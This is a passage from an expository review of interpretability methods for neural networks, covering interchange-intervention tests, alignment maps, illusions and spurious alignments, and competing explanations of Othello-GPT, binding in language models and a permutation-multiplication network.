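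None of the pairs scored perfectly in those middle layers. Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the model holds different partial results for different inputs, and they combined several simple algorithms into one that chooses among them according to the input. The total, x + y + z, scored perfectly in every layer, even before the model had added anything. This result is trivial because swapping everything that affects the answer always produces the source's answer. A high IIA is therefore informative only if the hypothesis concerns the intermediate steps.

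### Price tags in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, extended DAS so that it also learns how many coordinates each variable needs. They used it on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights. The task was to say "yes" if a price lay between two limits and "no" otherwise, and Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The researchers wrote down four algorithms that would all solve the task perfectly:

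| Algorithm | Variable they swapped | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | That check, and whether the price is below the upper limit | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The point halfway between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The two limits together | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

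A swap can separate these hypotheses. For example, the base input has limits of $2 and $6 and a price of $1, so the answer is "no". The source input has limits of $3 and $8 and a price of $5. If the network stores whether the price is above the lower limit, the swap brings in the source's "yes" for that check. Since $1 is also below the base's upper limit, the answer becomes "yes". If the network stores the midpoint of the limits, the swap brings in $5.50. The price of $1 is $4.50 from that midpoint, but the base's limits allow a distance of at most $2, so the answer stays "no". Swapping both limits also leaves the answer at "no", because $1 is not between $3 and $8.

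The boundary checks scored as high as Alpaca's own accuracy or slightly higher, which is possible because a swap sometimes corrects a mistake. The other two algorithms scored only 0.10 and 0.12 above their baselines. The single check scored higher than the pair of checks, but Wu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of aligning two variables at once, so the difference is not evidence that Alpaca ignores the upper limit.

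The alignment also held in conditions it had not been fitted to. The researchers learned a rotation using limits of $5.49 and $8.49, then tested it with $2.51 and $5.51. The IIA was 0.94 for the original limits and 0.95 for the new ones. The score for the pair of checks fell only to 0.83 when the researchers added irrelevant text before the question or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". Even on questions Alpaca got wrong, the IIA was 0.71, which suggests the model was carrying out the same checks and narrowly missing the right answer.

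This is good evidence for the boundary checks over the two rivals, but weaker evidence that the list of hypotheses was complete. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even a hypothesis with an IIA of 100% might not be the only correct description, and other work has shown that wrong hypotheses can also score well.

### Othello: black and white, or mine and yours?

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A player captures a line of the opponent's discs by enclosing it between two of their own, and the captured discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million random games. It received only the list of moves, such as A4 or H6, and learned to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

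The researchers trained probes to label each square as black, white or empty, to test whether the network kept track of the board internally. Linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, were wrong at least 20% of the time, while probes with a layer of hidden neurons were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. The researchers then adjusted the activations until the probe labelled one disc a different colour, and the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. They concluded that the network used a representation of the board, but not one with a simple linear form.

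Neel Nanda, who had led the grokking project, suspected that the network had a simpler underlying representation. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes Nanda's weekend investigation. Nanda first swapped activations between similar games, without a particular algorithm in mind, and noticed that some neurons were active on every other move. One responded when square D1 was white and E2 was black on odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours on even-numbered moves. This made sense if the network recorded whether each disc belonged to the player whose turn it was.

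The same idea explains why the linear probes had failed. Suppose the network stores +1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's. A black disc is then stored as +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's, so a linear probe, which gives that number a fixed weight, can't identify black discs. A probe with hidden neurons can, because it can combine the number with whose turn it is.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that changing the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours" raised the accuracy of linear probes from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. They then tested the "mine" and "yours" directions by adding one or the other to the network's activations, to alter its representation of the board. They counted the illegal moves the network predicted and the legal moves it missed, judged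 by the altered board. Adding the direction reduced the average from 2.72 errors to 0.10. Erasing a disc in the same way reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

The correction came from probes and interventions, with some help from inspecting neurons, rather than from interchange tests alone. The original interventions had worked almost as well, with an average of 0.12 errors, even though the researchers were thinking in terms of black and white, because changing a disc from black to white produces the same altered board as changing it from "mine" to "yours". Their success therefore showed that the network used the board, but not which variables it used to record the board.

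The failure of the linear probes was the clue to the framing error. Nanda took it seriously because of the broad hypothesis that networks store features as directions in their activations. Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had independently predicted that the more complex probe was doing calculations of its own on top of a linear representation. Inspection and hypothesis testing both contributed to the correction. Inspecting the alternating neuron gave Nanda new variables to test, and interventions confirmed that the network used them.

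Later results support the new description. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports a linear probe with 99.4% accuracy in one layer. Removing the directions that probe used and training a new one lowered accuracy to 33%, the rate for random guessing among three options, so that layer seems to contain no second linear copy of the board. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on several variants of the game and found that directions learned for one variant could change the network's representation of the board in another almost as effectively.

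The network's internal representation of the board does not explain everything the network does. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that from about halfway through a game, the network often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. It may use a shortcut when few squares are left. Altering the internal board still changed the network's moves late in the game, so it seems to use more than one method at the same time.

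### How language models look up who loves what

Researchers can also use swaps to look for several methods at once. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how a language model answers a question about facts it has just read, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The prevailing view was that the model finds the answer by position, working out that Tim is in the fourth clause and then retrieving the food from that clause.

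Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed two alternatives. In a *lexical* mechanism, the model carries the name "Tim" forward and looks for the food attached to it. In a *reflexive* mechanism, it carries a pointer directly to "tea". The model needs a mechanism other than the lexical one to answer "Who loves tea?", because it reads from left to right. When it processes "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", it has not yet seen "tea", so it cannot attach that word to the name.

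The researchers designed a source text for which the three mechanisms predict different answers: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They recorded the model's activations at the end of this question and inserted them at the same point in the original text.

| What the swap carries over | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|
| The position, "second clause" | jam |
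| The name "Ann" | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| Nothing relevant | tea |

The experiments tested several models on lists of 20 clauses. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, position explained most answers about clauses at the beginning and end of the list but only about 20% of those about clauses in the middle, where the model relied mainly on the other two mechanisms. The lexical mechanism mattered most when the question asked for the last item in a clause, and the reflexive one when it asked for the first.

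The model could have answered "pie" in this test because the swap carried over either a pointer to the answer or the answer itself. To find out which, the researchers changed the source text so that Ann loved cod. After a swap at the usual layer, the model did not answer "cod", as expected if the swap carried over a pointer, since the original text did not mention cod. After a swap one layer later, when the model had retrieved the answer, it did answer "cod".

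Some answers matched none of the three predictions. Most were foods from clauses near the predicted position, which suggested that the position mechanism was imprecise in the middle of the list. The researchers included this imprecision in a combined formula, with a broad peak around the position and a sharp peak for each of the other mechanisms. They fitted the formula to part of their data and compared its predictions with the model's answer probabilities on the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored an average of 0.95. Replacing the broad peak with a sharp one lowered the score to 0.85. The position mechanism alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from giving every clause the same probability.

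The overall pattern held in nine models with 2 billion to 72 billion weights. The researchers tested two of these models on ten versions of the task. The pattern also held when they added filler sentences between the clauses, though the balance between the mechanisms changed when they added a lot.

This is the clearest success for hypothesis-first work among these examples. Earlier researchers had framed the question as if there were one mechanism. Their strongest evidence for it came from texts with only two or three clauses, which have at most one clause in the middle. Longer lists had given weaker results without showing what was missing. The new swaps were more informative because each rival hypothesis predicted a different answer, and the researchers also examined the answers that none of them predicted.

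### Learning from a low score

A low IIA shows that at least one of several assumptions is false. The algorithm may be wrong, but the variable could also be in another layer, or the network could store it in a form that no rotation can isolate. The search may have settled on a poor rotation. The network may also use the algorithm for only some inputs, or make too many mistakes to match an algorithm that always gets the task right. Wu and colleagues therefore say that failing to find an alignment does not prove that the structure is absent.

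How good a score is also depends on the task. A score of 0.60 may be no better than a random rotation would get in a yes-or-no task, but it would be impressive in a task with 20 possible answers. Even when a low score is correctly calibrated, researchers can't tell from it what to try next. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) observes that researchers typically still need to specify the whole high-level algorithm before they can investigate it.

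Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, try to get more information out of the failures. Their method sorts the inputs into groups within which the hypothesis works:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find an alignment for the candidate variable, even if its IIA is mediocre.
3. Swap activations between pairs of inputs in both directions. Link two inputs if both swaps give the predicted answer, and look for large groups in which every input is linked to every other.
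4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, and use it to work out what the members have in common.

The 2021 study of BERT had already looked for the largest group of this kind, but mainly to measure how well the algorithm fitted. The hypothesis holds exactly for every swap in a perfectly linked group, but Li and colleagues accept groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked, because perfect groups are hard to compute and a few failures could break up an otherwise consistent group.

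They demonstrated the method on a version of GPT-2 small trained to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are simple comparisons between words in the input. They started with a deliberately crude hypothesis with only one variable, the final answer. At one location in layer 7, this variable had an IIA of about 0.78. Sorting the inputs produced one group where "A and B" was false and another where it was true.

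When "A and B" is false, the final answer is the same as C, so a location that holds only C looks as if it holds the answer. Swapping between groups reveals the difference. Suppose everything is false in the base, while in the source "A and B" is true and C is false. The crude hypothesis predicts that the answer will change to "true", but the swap brings in only C, which is false, so the answer stays "false". Based on this result, the researchers split the final answer into "A and B" and C. They then repeated the procedure on "A and B" and separated out A.

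The result distinguished the network's method from "(A or C) and (B or C)", which always gives the same answers but computes them differently. In the group where "A and B" is true, the final answer is always true, so swapping answers within that group could never be expected to change the output. The useful evidence came from the other group and from the failed swaps between the two groups.

Li and colleagues tested the position hypothesis on questions about who loves what, using lists of ten clauses. The method revealed the hypothesis's weakness without the researchers having to specify where to look. Only 24% of all pairs of inputs were linked, and the largest consistent group was mainly questions about the first three clauses and the last one. A classifier that used only the clause number selected inputs with an IIA of 90%. One that used features from inside the model reached 98%, so the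 clause number did not capture the whole difference.

They also examined a supposed "language" variable in Llama 3.1 8B, which earlier methods should have separated from other facts about a city, such as its country. Its IIA was only 14.3%. After sorting, they found that swaps worked among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking cities (IIA around 98%) but mostly failed between languages. The variable distinguished a few large groups of cities and did not represent language in general.

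The method can therefore reveal a missing variable or show that a hypothesis covers only some inputs. But researchers still have to choose the task and the first candidate, and Li and colleagues have mostly tested hypotheses with a single variable. Researchers also have to recognise what the inputs in a group have in common. In the logic task, they already had A, B and C as possible labels, but in the language task, the model's internal features gave only weak hints, and the pattern became obvious when the researchers looked at the cities.

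## Can a wrong hypothesis pass a swapping test?

A hypothesis can be wrong and still predict the result of every swap. Suppose the network that adds x, y and z stores x and y separately at one location because it has not added them yet, but a researcher believes the location stores the sum x + y. They choose the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 7, 9) and swap the whole location. The swap brings in 4 and 7, later layers add both to the base's 3, and the answer is 14. The hypothesis also predicts 14, which is the source's sum, 11, plus the base's 3. The network's answer matches the prediction for every pair of inputs, so the IIA would be 100% and a better source would not help.

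A researcher can distinguish them with a finer swap that replaces only the part of the location that would hold x. If the location stores both numbers, the network adds the source's 4 to the base's 2 and 3 and returns 9. If it stores only the sum, no swap can give the right answer reliably, because the sources (4, 7, 9) and (5, 6, 9) both leave 11 at the location, yet replacing x should give 9 with the first source and 10 with the second. But a researcher who already has a perfect score has little reason to try the finer swap.

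### When the map does the work

The result of a swapping test also depends on how freely researchers may re-describe the activations before they swap them. DAS only rotates them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that limit, when the *alignment map* that re-describes the activations can be any reversible function. They proved that a perfect alignment then exists between any network and any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

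1. The possible inputs form a list, even an endless one, as all finite texts do.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that produces it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match each step of the algorithm with a separate group.
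5. The network solves the task.

The proof works because an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. Each input produces distinct activations, so the map can match them to whatever values the algorithm's variables should have for that input. A swap then mixes values from two runs, and the map can translate the mixture into any activations, including ones that make the network give the predicted answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting. The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

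They therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, starting with the task of comparing two pairs of objects. When the maps were rotations, the IIA for the algorithm that checks each pair dropped substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the variables are easier to find earlier in the network. When the maps were small neural networks, however, the IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% even on a network with random weights. The IIA for one algorithm, which stores only the first object, stayed near 50% with every map. The researchers suspect their maps were too small for it.

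The results for language models were more extreme. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". The candidate algorithm has one variable, which records which name is repeated. Sutter and colleagues tested models with 31 million to 410 million weights from Pythia, a family of open language models. Only the two largest learned the task. Yet IIA reached 100% on models of every size when their weights were still random. With an eight-layer map, IIA on the largest model was nearly 100% throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

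These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes the network can do the task. A network with random weights has not learned any algorithm, so the map must have learned to solve the task from whatever information the activations contained about the input.

With rotations, by contrast, IIA rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. A rotation can't look up individual inputs, so most of the computation has to come from the network. But using only rotations assumes the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks store each variable along fixed directions in their activations. If a network stores some variable in another form, the researcher may reject the correct algorithm. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*, because unrestricted maps let any hypothesis pass and there is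 no principled way to choose a point in between.

How much this matters depends on how networks store variables. In August 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which anyone had found a causal variable stored non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store information this way. Sutter and colleagues think the evidence for non-linear storage is stronger than this suggests. In the task with names, they lean towards the linear hypothesis because the rotations' scores matched the model's accuracy, but they say they cannot justify this intuition formally. The rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model, so even rotations may have learned part of the task.

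### A dormant direction

Restricting the map to a single direction does not remove the problem entirely. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network of three hidden neurons that returns its input unchanged:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

output = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3

Only h3 carries the input to the output. The neuron h1 also varies with the input, but it is *disconnected* because its output weight is 0. The neuron h2 is *dormant*, meaning that it is always 0 but changing its value would change the output.

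If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the two runs differ by 4 in h1 and by 0 in h2. Swapping along the diagonal direction that combines h1 and h2 equally spreads this difference over both neurons, adding 2 to each, so the base's activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had replaced the input with 5. But h3 is still 1. The output changed because the swap used the difference in h1, which is disconnected from the output, to activate h2, which is normally dormant.

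Makelov and colleagues looked for this *subspace illusion* in GPT-2 small, using the task with names. Earlier researchers had traced the behaviour mainly to attention heads and found no significant contribution from the block of neurons in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in that block that seemed to record the position of the repeated name. For comparison, they found another such direction in the *residual stream*, the running list of numbers that every layer adds to.

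| What they swapped | Drop in preference for the right name | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole block of neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The preference is the difference between the logits of the two names, so a drop of more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name. Swapping the whole block had almost no effect, but swapping one direction inside it removed nearly half the preference. Most of that effect disappeared when the disconnected part of the direction was removed. The block has 3,072 neurons but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no influence on the rest of the network. Swaps could therefore probably give similarly misleading results in many layers.

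Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that 4.2% is a very low IIA for a model that solves the task 91.6% of the time, so they would conclude that DAS had found nothing in the block. The preference can also halve without changing any answers, for instance if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025.

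They also object to testing a direction by removing its disconnected part. In the three-neuron network, raising h3 by 2 and lowering h2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so even the direction of h3 has a disconnected part. Without that part, swapping 5 into 1 along h3 gives 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore reject the one neuron that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. Wu and colleagues argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, and that a swap using such a direction may still reveal something real about the network.

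Makelov and colleagues had acknowledged that the distinction is artificial in their small example, where rotating the axes can swap the roles of the good and bad directions. In GPT-2, they argue, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components. They also defend their measure on the grounds that several components often contribute to the same signal, so three that each remove half the preference would together change the answer.

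The reply shows that a direction can have a large disconnected part and still be the right one, and that the GPT-2 result was not a case of a wrong hypothesis getting a high IIA. But it is still odd that swapping one direction has an effect when swapping the whole block has none. This could happen if the block held the information twice and the two effects cancelled out, but Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that so many layers would contain such pairs. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the original paper. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute goes away once researchers state their goals, because an alignment can help predict and control a network even if it misrepresents the mechanism, but that doesn't help someone who wants to know which algorithm the network runs.

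### Joining unrelated directions

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem that does not require a disconnected direction. Suppose one direction in a language model separates masculine from feminine subjects, and another controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. English verbs don't depend on gender, so a competent model does not need to link the two. But a linear map can join them so that swapping the gender changes the verb, as if the model followed the rule "the man is, the woman are". The researchers found such a map for a Pythia model with a billion weights. It needed only slightly more freedom than DAS has, which was the ability to stretch and skew two of the coordinates after the rotation.

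That rule is implausible, but the same kind of map also let a plausible hypothesis pass. An interpretability benchmark had suggested that Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers using a variable that records whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so swapping this variable from the second sum into the first should give 81. Rotations could not align the variable, but the slightly freer map could, and it passed on sums it had not been fitted to.

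Two further results suggest that the model was not using the two coordinates found with the map. Deleting them lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs left it at about 99.1%. Other components may have compensated, so this is strong evidence but not proof. The researchers could also train maps in which the carry signal changed the answer by amounts other than 10, which makes no sense as a carry. They proved that linear maps can always join two such directions if the directions separate the inputs and control the outputs clearly enough. A similar proof covers pure rotations under stricter conditions.

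Plotting the two coordinates can help identify these cases. When the researchers aligned a genuine variable, subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects lay in separate regions, each of which produces the matching verb form. In the spurious cases, both groups lay in a region where the output did not change, so the swap had to move them out of it to change the output.

### Many perfect explanations

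Méloux and colleagues counted the explanations that fit the tiny XOR network described earlier. They found 45,543 when they started with circuits and another 159 when they started with two candidate algorithms.

As the researchers widened the two hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

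Inspection-first work therefore has this problem too. The two sets of counts come from different searches, so they don't show which practice is worse. If anything, the circuit counts are too low, because the researchers skipped the largest circuits. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one either.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat a match with a proposed algorithm as necessary but not sufficient for a correct interpretation. They try to avoid proposing an algorithm by comparing the activations of two networks, along with variants altered only in parts that don't matter for the task, to judge whether the two networks use the same algorithm. A researcher who already understands a small network could use this method to interpret a larger one, but the method cannot identify an algorithm by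 itself.

### Certifying a match from a list

If many explanations fit, researchers can look for interventions on which they disagree. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, turned this into a procedure with a guarantee:

1. Collect all the candidates that fit the network's behaviour on ordinary inputs.
2. Find an intervention for which at least two candidates predict different results, and run it on the network.
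3. Discard the candidates that predicted the wrong result.
4. Repeat until no intervention within a set cost limit would separate the candidates that remain.

Several candidates may remain. If the true explanation was among the original candidates, every remaining one correctly predicts how the network responds to all interventions within the limit, including those that nobody ran.

Khanzadeh and colleagues tested this on networks that take three handwritten digits as input. The first digit is a pointer that selects the left digit if it is below 5 and the right digit otherwise. The network outputs whether the selected digit is 5 or more. In the ordinary images, large digits were reddish and small ones greenish, so a network could succeed by using shape, colour or a mixture of the two. The candidates covered infinitely many such mixtures. Whenever the true one was among them, the procedure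 worked, and all 1,728 certificates were correct. In one setting, it needed an average of 13.6 changes to each image.

The researchers then built three networks that broke an assumption shared by all the candidates. Every candidate included a unit that recorded the pointer's size and determined which digit the network selected. The new networks contained this unit but used a separate one to select the digit, so changing the original unit had no effect. When the procedure could intervene on that unit and had an intervention limit of 1, where replacing one digit counts as 1, 97% of the runs ended with a void certificate. The procedure only ran interventions on which the candidates disagreed, and they all agreed about what the unit did.

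A framing error violates the one condition this guarantee depends on. The procedure can still finish normally, and Khanzadeh and colleagues note that the certificate is then void "silently". The assumptions that all the candidates share are the least likely to be tested, because testing them doesn't help tell the candidates apart.

Random interventions can test those assumptions by accident. Twenty random interventions run after the procedure finished exposed 69% of the void certificates. Choosing every intervention at random ruled out every candidate in 97% of runs. But in the image experiments, random testing took more than eight times as much work as the targeted procedure. The task was also easier than it would be in a language model, because each digit had a single known unit and the researchers did not have to learn an alignment first.

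### How defenders respond

Researchers who use swapping tests recommend several precautions, the simplest of which is to use simple maps. In *Parasite Features*, rotations could not consistently align either the false grammar rule or the carry variable, but slightly more flexible maps let both pass. This is a good practical reason to start with rotations, though they may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly.

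Researchers can also test an alignment on inputs it was not fitted to. Wu and colleagues criticise an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. To pass, the direction only has to make the model return the source's answer. But the new inputs have to differ in a way that matters. In the task with names, Sutter and colleagues' complex maps worked on new sentences but failed on names that had not appeared in training.

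The score also depends on which swaps researchers run. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) asks them to state in advance which inputs and interventions a score covers, since swapping a tenth of an algorithm's variables at a time tests a different claim from swapping half. With a fixed number of random tests, about 740 are enough to estimate a score to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. Asiaee's method also lets researchers search for failures, then corrects the average for testing some cases more heavily than others. These steps make the score more reliable, but a location that stores x and y separately would still score 100% as a location for x + y.

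Researchers can also repeat the search on a network with random weights. If the score is just as high, the map is probably solving the task by itself. A related control, borrowed from research on probes, measures how well the map can memorise arbitrary answers. These controls would have revealed the problem with the complex maps, but not the mistake about x + y. An untrained network would not go on to add the two numbers, so only the trained network would pass the test, and the wrong hypothesis would look well supported.

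To catch that mistake, researchers need to state a rival hypothesis, such as that the location stores two separate numbers, and find a swap for which the two hypotheses predict different answers. Researchers caught the same mistake this way in the earlier experiment with "taxi" and "car".

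## Why did three studies of the same permutation network reach different algorithms?

Rival hypotheses often come from another team, as happened with a small network that multiplies permutations. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task and architecture and concluded that the network sorts permutations into sets. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, then found structure that both teams had missed. (This is a different Wu from the one who led the Alpaca study.)

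### Multiplying permutations

A *permutation* of five objects moves them around among five places. Applying one permutation and then another gives a third, called their product. In the product xy, y is applied first. Suppose y swaps the objects in places 2 and 3, and x swaps those in places 1 and 2. Then xy moves the object in place 1 to place 2, the one in place 2 to place 3, and the one in place 3 to place 1. But yx moves the object in place 1 to place 3, so the order matters, unlike in addition.

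These 120 permutations form a *group*, meaning that any two combine into another and each can be undone. The group is called S5. The network receives x and y and has to pick their product from the 120 candidates. It has one hidden layer, with 128 neurons in the first two studies. Each neuron stores one number for every possible x and one for every possible y. It adds the two numbers for its inputs and applies a ReLU. To score a candidate, the network multiplies each neuron's result by an output weight for that candidate, sums the products, and adds a fixed amount called the candidate's *bias*.

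The teams disagreed about subgroups, cosets and representations. Even and odd permutations illustrate all three. You can build any permutation by swapping two objects at a time, and however you do it, the number of swaps for a given permutation is either always even or always odd. The 60 even permutations are a *subgroup* because multiplying any two of them gives another even one. The 60 odd permutations are a *coset* of that subgroup because multiplying every even permutation by the same swap gives all the odd ones. Another subgroup contains the 24 permutations that leave the object in place 5 where it is. Its cosets group the permutations by where they move that object.

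A *representation* assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two permutations' matrices gives the matrix of their product. The simplest useful one assigns the number 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones. It works because two odd permutations combine to make an even one, and (−1) × (−1) = 1. Another representation assigns each permutation the 5 × 5 matrix that rearranges five coordinates in the same way. These matrices never change the direction in which all five coordinates are equal. Removing that direction leaves the four-dimensional *standard* representation, which is *irreducible* because it contains no smaller representation. S5 has seven irreducible representations.

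### How the network tells even from odd

All three teams found neurons that work out whether the product is even or odd. Write s(x) for the number 1 or −1 assigned to x. In the version that Wu and colleagues describe, the circuit needs two neurons:

N1 = max(0, s(x) − s(y))
N2 = max(0, s(y) − s(x))

| x | y | N1 | N2 | 1 − N1 − N2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 0 | 0 | 1 | even |
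| even | odd | 2 | 0 | −1 | odd |
| odd | even | 0 | 2 | −1 | odd |
| odd | odd | 0 | 0 | 1 | even |

Neither neuron alone determines the sign of the product. N1, for example, is zero in three of the four cases, and the product is odd in one of those. The sign comes from both neurons together with the bias, which supplies the 1 in the fifth column. The network multiplies this sign by s(z) for each candidate z, so candidates with the same parity as the product score 1 and the others score −1.

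This rules out half the candidates. The three accounts differ on how the network chooses among the remaining 60.

### The first account: multiplying matrices

Chughtai's team started from the Fourier method for modular addition. The cosine and sine of an angle are the entries of a 2 × 2 rotation matrix, and rotations are a representation of modular addition. The team generalised this to any finite group:

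1. Look up the matrices for x and y.
2. Multiply them, which gives the matrix for xy.
3. For each candidate z, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes z, and add up the numbers on the diagonal (the *trace*).

If z is correct, the last multiplication gives the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. The paper's acknowledgements credit Sam Marks with the core idea and trace the project to a conversation at a party. So the candidate algorithm seems to have come largely from mathematics, before anyone had studied this network's weights in detail.

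The evidence looked strong. In the main model, the traces for the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible independent directions, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of the standard representation's 4 × 4 matrices. The researchers also recovered the matrix for xy from the hidden neurons. When they removed the directions that held the standard matrix for xy, the loss rose from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

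These results show that the neurons contain the matrix entries for the product and that the network depends on them, but not that the network computed them by multiplying two matrices. Chughtai and colleagues worked out this multiplication for the sign, where it means multiplying two numbers, but they did not explain how a layer of ReLUs would multiply larger matrices.

One of their predictions also failed. They expected networks to prefer representations with fewer dimensions and to choose arbitrarily between those of equal size. S5 has two four-dimensional representations, the standard one and a version multiplied by the sign of each permutation. In 50 training runs, the networks learned the standard one much more often.

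### The second account: sorting into cosets

Stander and colleagues also noticed early on that activations were concentrated on particular representations. They reinterpreted this after plotting histograms of the neurons' values before the ReLU. One neuron took only a few distinct values, and each value corresponded to one coset of a subgroup with 20 members.

S5 has only 156 subgroups, so the team could test every neuron against all of them. They did the same for S6, the group of permutations of six objects, which has 1,455 subgroups. For each subgroup, they added up a neuron's variation within each coset and divided the sum by the neuron's total variation. In 128 S5 models and 100 S6 models, more than 99.2% of neurons scored below 1 for at least one subgroup. That threshold is lenient, but most of these neurons scored below a millionth. Removing the neurons that never scored below 1 left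 accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 models.

Their worked example is a neuron that helps detect whether the product moves the object in place 5 to place 1. This happens only if y moves the object to some place and x moves it on from there to place 1. The neuron stores these numbers:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For x, if it moves the object in this place to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
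| For y, if it moves the object in place 5 to this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The two numbers cancel if y moves the object in place 5 to the same place from which x brings an object to place 1. If y moves the object in place 5 to place 4 but x brings the object in place 2 to place 1, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4. This activates the neuron, whose output weights favour answers that do not move the object in place 5 to place 1. With places 2 and 4 exchanged, the sum is −4, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. There are 25 combinations of a starting place and a destination, and knowing which of them apply is enough to identify the product.

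The coset account doesn't require multiplying matrices, but it fits the logits as well as the matrix account does. The trace of a permutation's standard matrix is one less than the number of objects the permutation leaves in place. The first account therefore scores z by the number of objects that z and the true product move to the same place, minus one. The second account counts the cosets that z and the true product share, which equals that number of objects. The two scores always differ by one, so comparing them with the logits could not have separated the accounts.

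The framing error was to mistake a true but partial property for the whole mechanism. The neurons do use the entries of representation matrices, and matrix multiplication was a natural guess after generalising the Fourier method. But the ablations compared the proposed algorithm with leftover noise, not with another algorithm that used the same directions. Researchers found such an algorithm when they re-examined the values before the ReLU.

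### The third account: vectors that change places

Wu and colleagues argued that the coset account was also incomplete. Many sets of stored numbers cancel when they should, but some of them also sum to nearly zero when they shouldn't, so a network that used those sets would perform badly. The account also explained little about the output weights and left out the bias.

They returned to the weights, using both earlier results. For each neuron, they identified the representation it used and worked out which combination of matrix entries it had stored. The combinations were simple enough to describe with a few vectors. In the models that fit their account, one vector, a, was the same for all the neurons that used a given representation, and the other vectors formed tight clusters.

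For the standard representation, there are five clusters, with centres evenly spaced in four-dimensional space. Each centre corresponds to one of the five objects, and the matrix for a permutation moves the centres exactly as the permutation moves the objects. The equivalent for four objects is easier to picture because the vectors point to the corners of a tetrahedron. The team calls such a set of vectors a *ρ-set*, after the Greek letter rho that mathematicians use for a representation.

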